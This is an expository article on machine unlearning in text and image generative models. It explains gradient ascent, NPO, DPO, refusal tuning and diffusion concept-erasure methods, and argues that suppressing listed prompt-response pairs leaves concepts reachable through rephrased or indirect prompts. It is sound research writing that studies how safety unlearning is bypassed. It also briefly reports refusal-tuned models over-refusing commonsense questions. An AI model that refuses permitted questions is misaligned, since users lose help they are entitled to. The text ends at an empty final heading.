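# Why prompt-response unlearning fails to erase concepts from generative models, and which concept-level targets work better

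## Generative models and what unlearning is meant to do

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer produces, or no longer holds, some chosen content. Researchers first studied it in classifiers, which pick a label such as "dog" or "cat" from a fixed list, and aimed to cancel the effect of particular training examples. With generative models, which write text or make pictures, the aim has widened to removing concepts, such as a private individual, a cartoon character, a painter's style or a body of knowledge about pathogens. A concept can appear in many different outputs, and users can ask for it in many different ways.

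Interest in unlearning has grown fast. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) found 810 preprints on the subject up to 4 December 2024, 428 of them from that year. They start from the point that a model is not a database. Nobody can look up a person's entry and delete it, because training leaves its traces across the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in a form that people cannot easily read. A model assigns a probability to every output, given a prompt, so any request to forget has to be translated into a change in those probabilities.

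### From prompt to output

A large language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To continue a text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The model draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next position. If it draws "all", the probability that "the" comes next is 0.77.

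The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps. For "all the" it is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. For a prompt *x* and a response *y* of *n* tokens,

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} p(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1}).$$

A model answers a question the same way. When asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model gives "Charles" a high probability and then, given "Charles", gives "Darwin" a high probability too. Every factor in the product is conditioned on the prompt *x*, so rewording the question can change all of them. The new wording has its own distribution over responses, which the model computes from the same parameters.

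Softmax never returns exactly zero for a finite score, so every possible response keeps some probability. Saying that a model cannot produce a response can therefore only mean that the response's probability is too small to matter. A response with a probability of one in a hundred will appear about once in a hundred draws, but someone who looks only at the most likely answer will never see it. Operators can sharpen the distribution by dividing the scores by a temperature below 1. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. How often users see a rare response therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the training.

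Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion are diffusion models. In training, a fixed procedure adds random noise to real images in small steps until only noise is left, and a neural network, the denoiser, learns to predict the noise in a partly corrupted image. To generate an image, the model starts from noise and removes it step by step, gradually adding detail to a coarse structure (Lai, Song and colleagues, *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, 2025).

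Usually, as *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) describes, a text encoder such as CLIP first converts the prompt into a text embedding *e*, a list of numbers that represents what the words describe. The program then draws an array of pure noise, $x_T$. At each step, the denoiser takes the current noisy array and the embedding, but never the words themselves, and predicts the noise to subtract. Layers called cross-attention let the embedding act on the features of the emerging image, and a setting called the guidance scale controls how strongly it does so. The array is a compressed version of an image, which requires much less computation, a design that goes back to *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). After dozens of steps, a decoder expands the result into a full picture.

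The probability of one complete path from noise to image again takes the form of a product, with denoising steps in place of tokens:

$$p(x_{0:T} \mid e) = p(x_T) \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, e).$$

In practice, however, an image's probability is harder to compute than a sentence's. Anyone with access to a language model's token probabilities can compute how likely a given sentence is. A diffusion model can reach the same image through many denoising paths, so the image's probability is a sum over all of them, which takes a lot of computation. Developers instead train diffusion models on a bound on this probability, calculated from the denoiser's prediction errors.

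For the purposes of unlearning, text and image models can both be treated as a conditional distribution *p*(output | prompt). For a given prompt, the model spreads probability over all possible texts or images. It uses the same parameters for every prompt, and the number of possible prompts is practically unlimited. Training that changes the parameters for one prompt will usually alter the distribution for others, and nobody can tell in advance which ones or by how much.

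### Why people ask for it

Machine unlearning began as a response to privacy law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that companies delete their personal data. Researchers often take it to cover trained models too, though lawyers still dispute that reading. Regulators and rights holders have since taken legal action over generative models. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) note that Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros in 2024, though a court later overturned the fine, and that several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over their use of copyrighted content.

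Safety researchers worry instead that a model might help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. They often measure progress with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber risks. For image models, the pressing concern is sexual content. In the worst cases, the training data include child sexual abuse material or intimate pictures shared without the consent of the person shown. Bogen and colleagues think that removing such illegal material from the training data may be necessary, but not enough.

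These requests differ in how easily their targets can be located in the training data. A phone number is a specific string that someone can search for, but "how to synthesise a toxic molecule" is not in any one place. A high-school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, as Bogen and colleagues observe, and few people would want a model without high-school chemistry.

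### The retain-only model

When a request identifies specific data to remove, the ideal result can be defined precisely. The data to be removed is the forget set, *F*, and the rest of the training set, *D*, is the retain set. A model trained from scratch on the retain set alone has had no contact with *F*, so an unlearning procedure succeeds to the extent that its result resembles such a model.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the formal version. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so it yields a distribution over possible models. Exact unlearning requires the unlearned model to have the same distribution as the retain-only one. Approximate unlearning tolerates a small gap. In one common form, for every set *S* of possible models,

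$$\Pr[\text{unlearned} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{retain-only} \in S] + \delta,$$

and the same holds with the two models exchanged. Small values of ε and δ mean that the two are hard to tell apart. Agreement on a finite list of prompts, as Xu and colleagues point out, does not amount to exact unlearning.

The comparison with retraining also determines how much should be forgotten. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trained a model on mathematical reasoning traces without permission and must now unlearn them. Making the model fail on those particular questions is easy and proves little. If it still solves similar hard problems, the traces may still be influencing it, but a model trained only on the retained data might solve them too. Without that model for comparison, nobody can tell, so a lower score on the forgotten material is not automatically better.

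Almost nobody can build the reference for a large model. Retraining costs too much, and outside auditors rarely have the data, as Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*. Even in small experiments where researchers can afford to retrain, the reference is imperfect. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses a model trained only on the retained data but does not treat it as an oracle, because that data may contain information correlated with the forget set, and a different training recipe would have produced a different, equally valid model.

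A request to unlearn a concept poses another problem because it does not specify any training examples. Qiu and colleagues report that researchers usually assemble texts about the person or thing and use them as the forget set. However, a collection chosen for convenience can easily omit documents that contributed to the concept. In practice, the retain set is often a modest sample of examples on which the model's behaviour should stay the same, rather than all the remaining training data.

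### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues argue that "unlearning" now covers two goals, removal and suppression, that people wrongly treat as interchangeable. Achieving one does not by itself achieve the other. Removal means eliminating the influence of particular training data on the model's parameters. Suppression means making unwanted content less likely to appear in outputs, either through further training or through filters placed around the model.

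Removing the obvious data from a training set does not guarantee that the model loses the concept. A model retrained without one phone number may still produce that number, because it has learned from many others what phone numbers look like. A stronger example is CommonCanvas, an image model whose developers trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training set contains no unlicensed copyrighted image of Mickey Mouse, so it is already a retain-only model with respect to those images. But the set does include people's own photographs, some from places like Disney World, and the model produces a recognisable Mickey Mouse when given the prompt "Mickey Mouse". This is only one model and one character, but one counterexample is enough to show that removing the obvious data can leave the concept in place.

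Even if the forget set was too small, it is hard to decide what a larger one should include. A set of all the copyrighted Spiderman images someone can find leaves out children dressed as Spiderman for Halloween. A set of everything to do with comic books, spiders, the human form and the colours red and blue might remove the concept, but it would also remove a great deal that nobody wanted to lose. The retain-only model is only as well defined as the forget set, and for a concept the choice of forget set is partly arbitrary.

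Suppression has the opposite problem, because the information may remain in the parameters and surface under conditions the developers did not test. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman needs some representation of Spiderman to recognise him, so the system as a whole still has the concept even if the model inside it has lost it.

The difference between removing data and controlling outputs matters legally. Someone who never consented to the use of their data may want it removed and care little about outputs. By contrast, in 2019 the EU's Court of Justice required Google to keep certain links out of search results shown in member states, without necessarily requiring it to delete the underlying information. *SoK* (2025), a survey that sorts language-model unlearning methods by which of these goals they pursue, makes a similar distinction between data-protection law, which may demand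 strong guarantees of removal, and blocking harmful knowledge, which may need only control over outputs.

Yoon and colleagues would go further and reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that aim to match retraining on a precisely specified dataset. They would call lowering the probability of chosen outputs "suppression". They have a good case against sloppy claims, since a model that refuses every question about a topic can score well on many benchmarks while behaving nothing like a retrained one. Their proposal is less help to someone who wants to remove a concept, because a model can meet the retraining standard and still produce the concept. CommonCanvas is itself a retain-only model, so it meets that standard perfectly, but it can still draw the mouse.

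For concepts, then, the goal has to concern outputs, and it matters how many prompts the goal covers. Suppression in a narrow sense means that the content no longer appears under the training prompts or ordinary ones like them, though the model can still produce it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) puts most gradient-based methods at this level. Erasure is stronger and means that the model can no longer produce the content with reasonable probability under any prompt. Although the two outcomes are very different, Bogen and colleagues would probably call both suppression, since both concern the model's outputs.

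The phrase "any prompt" needs a qualification, because a user can paste a description of the erased content into the prompt. A capable model will reason from that description much as if the content had never been erased. Ilia Shumailov and co-workers named this effect "ununlearning". No change to the parameters could prevent it without also damaging the model's general ability to use information in its prompt. A fair test of erasure has to distinguish prompts that only ask for the content from prompts that supply it.

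Researchers' definitions of success have moved in the same direction. *A Survey on Generative Model Unlearning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that early studies counted a concept as forgotten if it failed to appear when the prompt named it. Meeting that test changes the output for one prompt, but other prompts can still produce the concept. Later work requires any output expressing the concept to be improbable, though the field has no agreed standard yet. The early goal constrains *p*(output | prompt) at a few listed prompts, while the later one constrains it at every prompt. However, training can use only a finite number of prompts and outputs, whether it lowers their probabilities or teaches the model a substitute. This raises the question of what a training objective must specify to remove a concept and not only some of its outputs.

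## The prompt-response objective and its variants

The most direct approach is to make a list. A developer collects pairs of a prompt *x* and an unwanted response *y*, then trains the model until each response is improbable after its prompt. If *F* is the list and θ stands for the model's parameters, the prompt-response objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\,[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)].$$

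The logarithm turns the product over tokens into a sum with one term for each token of *y*. The list can hold question-answer pairs or ordinary running text. In running text, the text before each token acts as its prompt. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, sort the common methods by which format they use. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation typically use running text, while refusal tuning and direct preference optimisation use question-answer pairs.

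### Gradient ascent

Language models learn by gradient descent on the loss −log *p*(*y* | *x*), which raises the probability of the training text. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the update, and *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) proposed it to make a model forget chosen strings of tokens. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain the usual rationale in *Negative Preference Optimization*. The model was trained by gradient descent on these examples, so ascending on them should roughly undo the effect.

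The softmax function determines what a single step does. If $z_v$ is the score of token *v*, then

$$\frac{\partial \log p(y_k)}{\partial z_v} = \mathbb{1}[v = y_k] - p(v),$$

where the first term is 1 for the unwanted token and 0 for every other. Pushing the log-probability down therefore lowers the unwanted token's score in proportion to $1 - p(y_k)$, and raises each other token's score in proportion to the probability it already has. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, one step of size 1 against "all" cuts its probability from 0.44 to 0.26. Most of the difference goes to the runner-up, "the", which rises from 0.33 to 0.47.

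Ascent concentrates probability on whichever token was already most likely, and does so more strongly the less likely its target was. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. For example, the same step against "that", which starts at 0.08, raises "all" from 0.44 to 0.51 and lowers "your" from 0.15 to 0.13, although "your" was not a target. These figures assume that each token's score can move independently, which the shared parameters of a real network prevent.

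For a diffusion model, the pair consists of a prompt *c* and an image. Training normally reduces the squared error in the denoiser's prediction of the added noise ε, so ascent increases it:

$$\min_\theta \; -\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) \rVert^2,$$

where $x_t$ is the image with noise added up to step *t*. The correspondence with text is looser than it looks. The prediction error gives only a lower bound on the image's log-probability, and pushing a lower bound down does not strictly guarantee that the quantity above it falls.

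### Why ascent damages the model

As *p*(*y* | *x*) approaches zero, its logarithm falls towards minus infinity, so the objective can always be pushed further. In ordinary training, the factor $1 - p(y_k)$ in the gradient shrinks as the right token becomes likely, which slows training down. Under gradient ascent, the same factor grows towards 1 as the token becomes unlikely, so the largest updates come from examples the model has already forgotten.

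Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. They tested it on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model first learns facts about 200 invented authors, with 20 questions on each, and then has to forget some of the authors. After six steps of gradient ascent on 1% of the authors, the model was closest to one retrained without them, but it then moved rapidly away. Adding a retain loss, which trains the model as usual on the retain set, did not prevent this. Stopping early would help, but the right moment varied from case to case, and they found no pattern.

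The damage also comes from words in the listed responses that are unrelated to the concept. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Forget the Token and Pixel*, studied models that answer questions about pictures. To make such a model forget Donald Trump, a developer might apply gradient ascent to the sentence "The main person depicted in this picture is President Donald Trump." Only a few of its tokens concern Trump, but ascent also lowers the probability of "The", "main" and "person", which the model needs for many other sentences. After this training, the model answered "The The The The".

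The same thing happens with images, since ascent on a picture of a fish also penalises the model for drawing water and hands correctly. Li and colleagues removed the tench, a freshwater fish, from Stable Diffusion with 16 steps on four images. The quality of other images collapsed, with an FID of 367.6 (FID measures how much generated images differ from a reference collection, so lower is better).

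To fix this, they apply ascent only to the tokens or pixels that show the concept, and ordinary descent to the rest. For the tench, this brought FID down to 72.3 and still removed the fish in every test. After the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA model was trained to forget Trump, its score for varied vocabulary was 97.4, compared with 6.3 under plain ascent. For images, however, the method needs an outline of the concept, which a painter's style doesn't have because it fills the whole canvas.

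Plain ascent damaged some of the models that Li and colleagues tried more than others. Qwen-VL kept a vocabulary score of 95.9 but scored only 12.0 for forgetting Trump in new pictures, while Phi-3 scored 82.0 for forgetting and 7.5 for vocabulary. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, found a similar split in small image classifiers. They compared 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones across many training settings, and most runs either did almost nothing or broke the model. On one forget set, which made up 0.2% of the data, some runs that alternated ascent with descent on the retained data did work, using about a quarter of the compute that retraining needs.

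Mavrothalassitis and colleagues attribute the failure of gradient ascent to the statistical dependence between the data to be forgotten and the data to be kept. If the forget set is chosen at random, its examples resemble the rest of the data, so a model retrained without them should do about as well on them as on any test set. For 1,000 forgotten examples, they prove that the chance of the two accuracies differing by five percentage points or more is below 1.4%. Gradient ascent drives accuracy on the forgotten examples towards zero, which is below the retrained model's accuracy.

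Their analysis of logistic regression, a simple classifier, shows how this happens. If a feature is equally common in the forget and retain sets and always indicates the same label, retraining leaves its weight unchanged, because the remaining data support it just as strongly. Simultaneous descent and ascent subtracts the forget set's average gradient from the retain set's. For this feature the two cancel, and the usual penalty on large weights then shrinks its weight to zero. The model has unlearned a feature that the retained data support, and in this setting leaving the model unchanged would have been better.

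The results apply only partly to concepts. A developer who wants a model never to draw a cartoon character does want it to fail on those images, so the argument about accuracy is weaker. The argument about dependence still applies, because texts about a person share grammar and most of their vocabulary with texts about everyone else. Developers still use ascent. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) includes it, with smaller steps on the forget set than on the retain set to limit the instability.

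### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimisation, or NPO, to slow the collapse. It compares the current model with a frozen copy of the original, $p_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

The ratio cannot be negative, so the expression inside the logarithm is always at least 1 and the loss is always at least 0. Without the added 1, the formula would reduce to gradient ascent, apart from constants, and the loss would have no lower bound.

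The gradient points in the same direction as gradient ascent's for each example, but a weight scales it:

$$W = \frac{2\,p_\theta^{\,\beta}}{p_\theta^{\,\beta} + p_{\text{ref}}^{\,\beta}}.$$

At the start of training, the two models agree and *W* is 1. With β = 1, the weight falls to 0.18 when the response is a tenth as likely as it was at the start, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely, so examples the model has already forgotten contribute almost nothing. A smaller β weakens this effect. At β = 0.1, a tenfold drop in likelihood lowers the weight only to 0.89, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

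Even with a bounded loss, the model can keep changing during training because it can approach the loss's floor without reaching it. For logistic regression, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the original model grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. On TOFU, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that could forget 10% of the authors with results statistically close to retraining while largely preserving the model's other abilities. When asked about a forgotten author, the model gave fluent but factually wrong answers.

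It is less clear how much of that success is due to the bound. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports results on MUSE-News, a benchmark built on news articles. Without a retain loss, the score for knowledge the model should have kept fell from 55.2 to 0 under both gradient ascent and NPO. With a retain loss, NPO kept that score at 40.5, but the score for knowledge to be forgotten fell only from 63.9 to 54.6, compared with 33.1 for a retrained model.

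### Refusal tuning and direct preference optimisation

Lowering the probability of one response leaves open what the model should say in its place. Refusal tuning settles this by training the model to give a fixed reply *r*, such as "I don't know", to each listed prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\,[\log p_\theta(r \mid x)].$$

Training on a refusal is ordinary gradient descent with a new target answer. Each step raises the score of every token in the refusal and lowers the scores of competing tokens, and the gradient shrinks as the refusal's probability approaches 1. The loss cannot fall below 0, so this method avoids the runaway steps of gradient ascent.

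Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, raises one response and lowers another at once. Developers normally use it to train chat models on pairs of answers that people have compared. For unlearning, the preferred answer is the refusal *r* and the rejected one is the original response *y*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(r\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(r\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right],$$

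where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>). Call the whole expression inside σ the margin, *m*. Each step increases log *p*(*r* | *x*) and decreases log *p*(*y* | *x*) with equal weight σ(−*m*), which starts at one half and fades as the margin grows. NPO is what remains after deleting the term for *r* and doubling the loss.

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two responses. A model can make the loss small by greatly lowering the probability of *y* while the refusal remains unlikely, and a third response may become the most probable. Refusal tuning prevents this because its loss approaches zero only if the refusal takes nearly all the probability at that prompt. Both methods have a drawback, however. On TOFU, Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to say "I don't know" also said it in reply to commonsense questions.

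### Mapping a prompt to an anchor

Image models cannot refuse a prompt in words, so researchers usually train them to draw a substitute, called an anchor. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, adopted anchors after first trying to maximise the training error. They stopped the loss from falling further once the error was large enough, and penalised changes to the parameters. Even so, long training produced noisy images, and removing the *Star Wars* robot R2D2 also degraded images of BB8, a related robot.

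Their method, Concept Ablation, makes the model treat a target prompt *c\** such as "photo of a Grumpy Cat" as it would treat an anchor prompt *c*, "photo of a cat". Formally, it minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions over paths from noise to image:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x_{0:T}\mid c)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c^*)\big).$$

KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions, and it is zero only when they are identical. Over whole denoising paths, it reduces to a comparison of noise predictions. A path's probability is a product over denoising steps, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum over steps. The starting noise has the same distribution in both cases, so it cancels and leaves a sum of KL divergences, one for each step.

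Each step draws the next array from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with a fixed variance $\sigma_t^2$. For two such distributions with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the log ratio at a point *z* is $(\lVert z-\mu_2\rVert^2 - \lVert z-\mu_1\rVert^2)/2\sigma_t^2$. Averaged over draws from the first distribution, the two squared distances differ by exactly $\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2$, which gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}.$$

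The mean is a fixed multiple of the current array minus a fixed multiple, $b_t$, of the predicted noise. Both prompts start the step from the same array, so only the predictions differ:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{b_t^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\,\lVert \epsilon(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c^*,t)\rVert^2.$$

Minimising the squared error between two noise predictions, with the right weight for each step, is therefore the same as matching the two distributions. *Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression for Pruned Diffusion Models* (Shirkavand, Yu and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is distillation, in which one model learns to copy another's outputs. Here the unlearned model copies the original's response to a different prompt, called the anchor. The anchor can also be an empty prompt, so that the model draws what it would without instructions.

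To remove Grumpy Cat, Kumari and colleagues had ChatGPT write 200 captions containing the word "cat" and generated 1,000 images from them. They then replaced "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in the captions and trained the model to predict the same noise for both versions. They also kept training on the plain cat captions, since "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat" and the change could otherwise spread to all cats. The method takes about five minutes per concept. A second variant, which learned more slowly, pairs the Grumpy Cat captions with the ordinary cat pictures and trains as usual, much as refusal tuning pairs a question with a new answer.

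Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, needs no separate anchor. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, begin with a target distribution in which an image becomes less likely the more recognisably it shows the concept *c*:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P(x)}{P(c\mid x)^{\eta}}.$$

By Bayes' rule, *P*(*c* | *x*) is proportional to *P*(*x* | *c*)/*P*(*x*). The gradient of the log-probability then contains only quantities that the model's noise predictions can approximate, with and without the prompt. The resulting loss is

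$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) - \big(\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t)]\big)\Big\rVert^2.$$

The term in square brackets is the direction in which the prompt normally moves the image. With η = 1, the trained model moves it just as far in the opposite direction.

The target distribution in the derivation covers every image, whatever the prompt, but the loss changes only the prediction made under the prompt *c*. How far the effect spreads to other prompts depends on which parameters the developer trains. The ESD-x version trains only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters, and removes Van Gogh's style mainly when the prompt names him. ESD-u trains the other layers and affects images whose prompts never mention the concept. This suits removing nudity, but it also strips features of Van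 Gogh's style from other artists' work.

ESD was built for the first generation of Stable Diffusion. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) calls the original method incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, a flow-matching model that predicts a velocity from noise towards an image. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes an adaptation that applies the same negative guidance to velocities and suppresses attention to the concept's words. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) still uses ESD as a baseline.

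Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, dispenses with training altogether. In cross-attention, matrices multiply each word's embedding to produce a key, which determines where in the image the word acts, and a value, which determines what it contributes. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replace each original matrix $W_0$ with the *W* that minimises

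$$\sum_{i}\lVert W e_i - W_0 a_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{j}\lVert W e_j - W_0 e_j\rVert^2.$$

The first sum gives each target embedding $e_i$ the keys or values of its anchor $a_i$, so that "Kelly McKernan", say, acts like "art". The second keeps a list of other concepts as they were. The expression is quadratic in *W*, so setting its derivative to zero gives the answer in one calculation:

$$W = \Big(\sum_i W_0 a_i e_i^{\top} + \sum_j W_0 e_j e_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_i e_i e_i^{\top} + \sum_j e_j e_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}.$$

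The edit takes less than a minute. The inverse exists only if the listed embeddings cover every dimension. *Empty SPACE* (2026) restates the objective with a third term that guarantees the inverse exists.

A single edit shows how the change spreads. With one target *e*, one anchor *a*, no preserved concepts and a penalty λ‖*W* − *W*<sub>0</sub>‖², the new output for any other embedding *u* is

$$W u = W_0 u + \frac{e^{\top}u}{\lambda + \lVert e\rVert^2}\,(W_0 a - W_0 e).$$

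Each embedding shifts in proportion to its overlap with the target's. This damages related concepts, and the list of preserved concepts limits the harm only up to a point. FID was 14.49 for the original model, 15.09 after UCE erased 100 artists, and 72.40 after it erased 500. A phrase whose embedding doesn't overlap with the target's keeps its old keys and values, even if it describes the same concept.

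### One output or a whole prompt

Gradient ascent, NPO and DPO are pair objectives, meaning they lower the probability of one listed output after one listed prompt. Because of the softmax derivative, most of that probability moves to responses that were already likely, which are often rewordings of the one just removed. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) tracked this during training. Under gradient ascent, probability first moved to likely paraphrases and later collapsed as the updates became too aggressive. Under NPO, it stayed on the paraphrases, and even on the listed prompts the model's answers remained considerably closer in meaning to the original ones than a retrained model's were.

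Refusal tuning and the anchor methods close that gap with prompt-level objectives, which replace everything the model produces at a listed prompt. *TRACE* (2025) proves this for an idealized attention edit. If a word has the same keys and values as its anchor in every layer and at every step, then any prompt containing the word yields the same distribution of images as the prompt with the anchor in its place. The proof treats each word's embedding separately, but text encoders such as CLIP mix information between words, so a real edit can only approximate this result. Even a perfect edit would not change what the model produces for prompts that don't contain the word.

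Prompt-level objectives therefore fail on prompts that nobody listed. Ye and colleagues found that, in language models, a refusal learned from direct questions carries over poorly to other question forms. Kumari and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to stop Stable Diffusion from reproducing eight memorised images. Many of ChatGPT's rewordings of the original captions still produced the images, so they added the rewordings that did so most often to the list of targets. The average rate of near-copies under the eight original captions then fell from 60.1% to 0.3%. After they ablated Van Gogh by name, the model could still produce his most famous picture from the prompt "starry night painting". They suggest that a developer who discovers such a prompt can add it to the targets too.

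## Why suppressing listed outputs leaves the concept in place

A model can meet a prompt-response objective perfectly and still go on producing the concept. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The objective constrains the model only at the listed prompts.
2. People can reach a concept from many prompts, and many different outputs express it.
3. Nothing in the objective fixes what happens away from the list.

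If all three hold, the concept's total probability can stay high however far training lowers the loss. To make "total probability" exact, let *C* be the set of outputs that express the concept, and let π(*x*) be the share of requests that use prompt *x*. Then

$$P(C) = \sum_x \pi(x) \sum_{y\in C} p(y\mid x).$$

Erasure requires the inner sum to be small for every prompt, but a pair objective acts directly on only the few terms of the double sum that someone listed.

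### From the list to the concept

Unlearning losses average over the listed prompts and contain no term for any other. A retain loss adds more prompts, but only to keep the model's behaviour on them unchanged. Anchor methods have the same limitation. *Unlearning Concepts in Diffusion Model via Concept Domain Correction* (Wu, Zhou et al., 2025) objects that these methods match the target to the anchor under a particular prompt template, when the aim is to match whole distributions. *Unlearn in Context* (Pham, Truong et al., 2026) makes a similar complaint about keywords. The text encoder maps the phrase "a photo of Barack Obama" to one fixed embedding, but a prompt can also call up Obama through a paraphrase, an attribute, an action or a scene.

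Questions can ask about the same fact in different ways. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses three types of question about the fact that the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff in 1986. A direct question names the shuttle and asks for the number of seconds. A reverse question gives the number and asks which shuttle it was. An indirect question asks how far into the flight "the disaster of January 1986" occurred, so the model must first work out which disaster that was. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) also uses indirect descriptions, identifying an invented leadership writer by birthplace and date of birth in one question and by the father's job as a civil engineer in another. Context can have a similar effect in image models. According to *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026), a model that has unlearned horses may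 still draw one for "a jockey at the racetrack".

The outputs that express a concept vary as much as the prompts. In a multiple-choice question, as Ye and colleagues point out, a model can give Stephen King's year of birth by answering "A", a token that training against "1947" does not target. Bogen and colleagues warn that techniques for suppressing pictures similar to one copyrighted image of Mickey Mouse may not work for pictures similar to another. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) discusses erased facts that a model can still infer from facts it has kept. For example, a model that has forgotten who a woman's uncle is can work it out if it knows who her father is and who his brother is.

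### A worked example

Suppose that users send four prompts equally often, and that each yields the concept with probability 0.9. At prompt 1, the most common wording of the concept has probability 0.6, other wordings of the same content total 0.3, and unrelated outputs make up the remaining 0.1. A developer lists prompt 1 with its most common wording for suppression. If training succeeds completely, that wording's probability falls to zero, and the other outputs at prompt 1 keep their relative proportions.

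The remaining outputs had a combined probability of 0.4, which is rescaled to 1, so the concept's probability at prompt 1 becomes 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Its average across the four prompts is (0.75 + 3 × 0.9)/4, or about 0.86. If the developer instead suppresses every output at prompt 1 that expresses the concept, which is the aim of a prompt-level objective, the average is still (0 + 3 × 0.9)/4 = 0.675.

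| What training suppresses | Concept at prompt 1 | Concept at prompts 2–4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One wording at prompt 1 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Every concept output at prompt 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.675 |

In the example, the concept can still appear in other responses to the listed prompts and in responses to other prompts. Objectives that target prompt-response pairs prevent neither, while prompt-level objectives prevent only the first.

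Listing more outputs helps less than one might expect. If the concept has probability *m* at a prompt and the listed outputs account for ℓ of it, suppressing them lowers the concept's probability to (*m* − ℓ)/(1 − ℓ). To lower it from 0.9 to 0.1 at prompt 1, the listed outputs would have to account for 0.889, almost 99% of the concept's original probability there.

These figures assume that the remaining outputs share the freed probability in proportion to what they had. *TILDE* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2026) adopts such a rule as an explicit target for images that do not show the concept, because common erasure objectives don't specify where the freed probability should go. In the example, the concept's probability at prompt 1 would fall to 0.3 if all the freed probability went to unrelated outputs, but would stay at 0.9 if it all went to the other wordings. Both outcomes score equally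 well under the pair objective.

Because of the squeezing effect, much of the probability can go to other wordings. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* gives an example from TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors. For a question about which language one author writes in, NPO reduced the probability of the listed answer from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model then answered "She mainly writes in English", which is still correct. The result depends on the model's probability distribution before unlearning. According to *ReLearn* (2025), if only one token was likely, suppressing it leaves a flatter distribution over random tokens, which hides the answer but can also make the text incoherent.

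### The objection from generalisation

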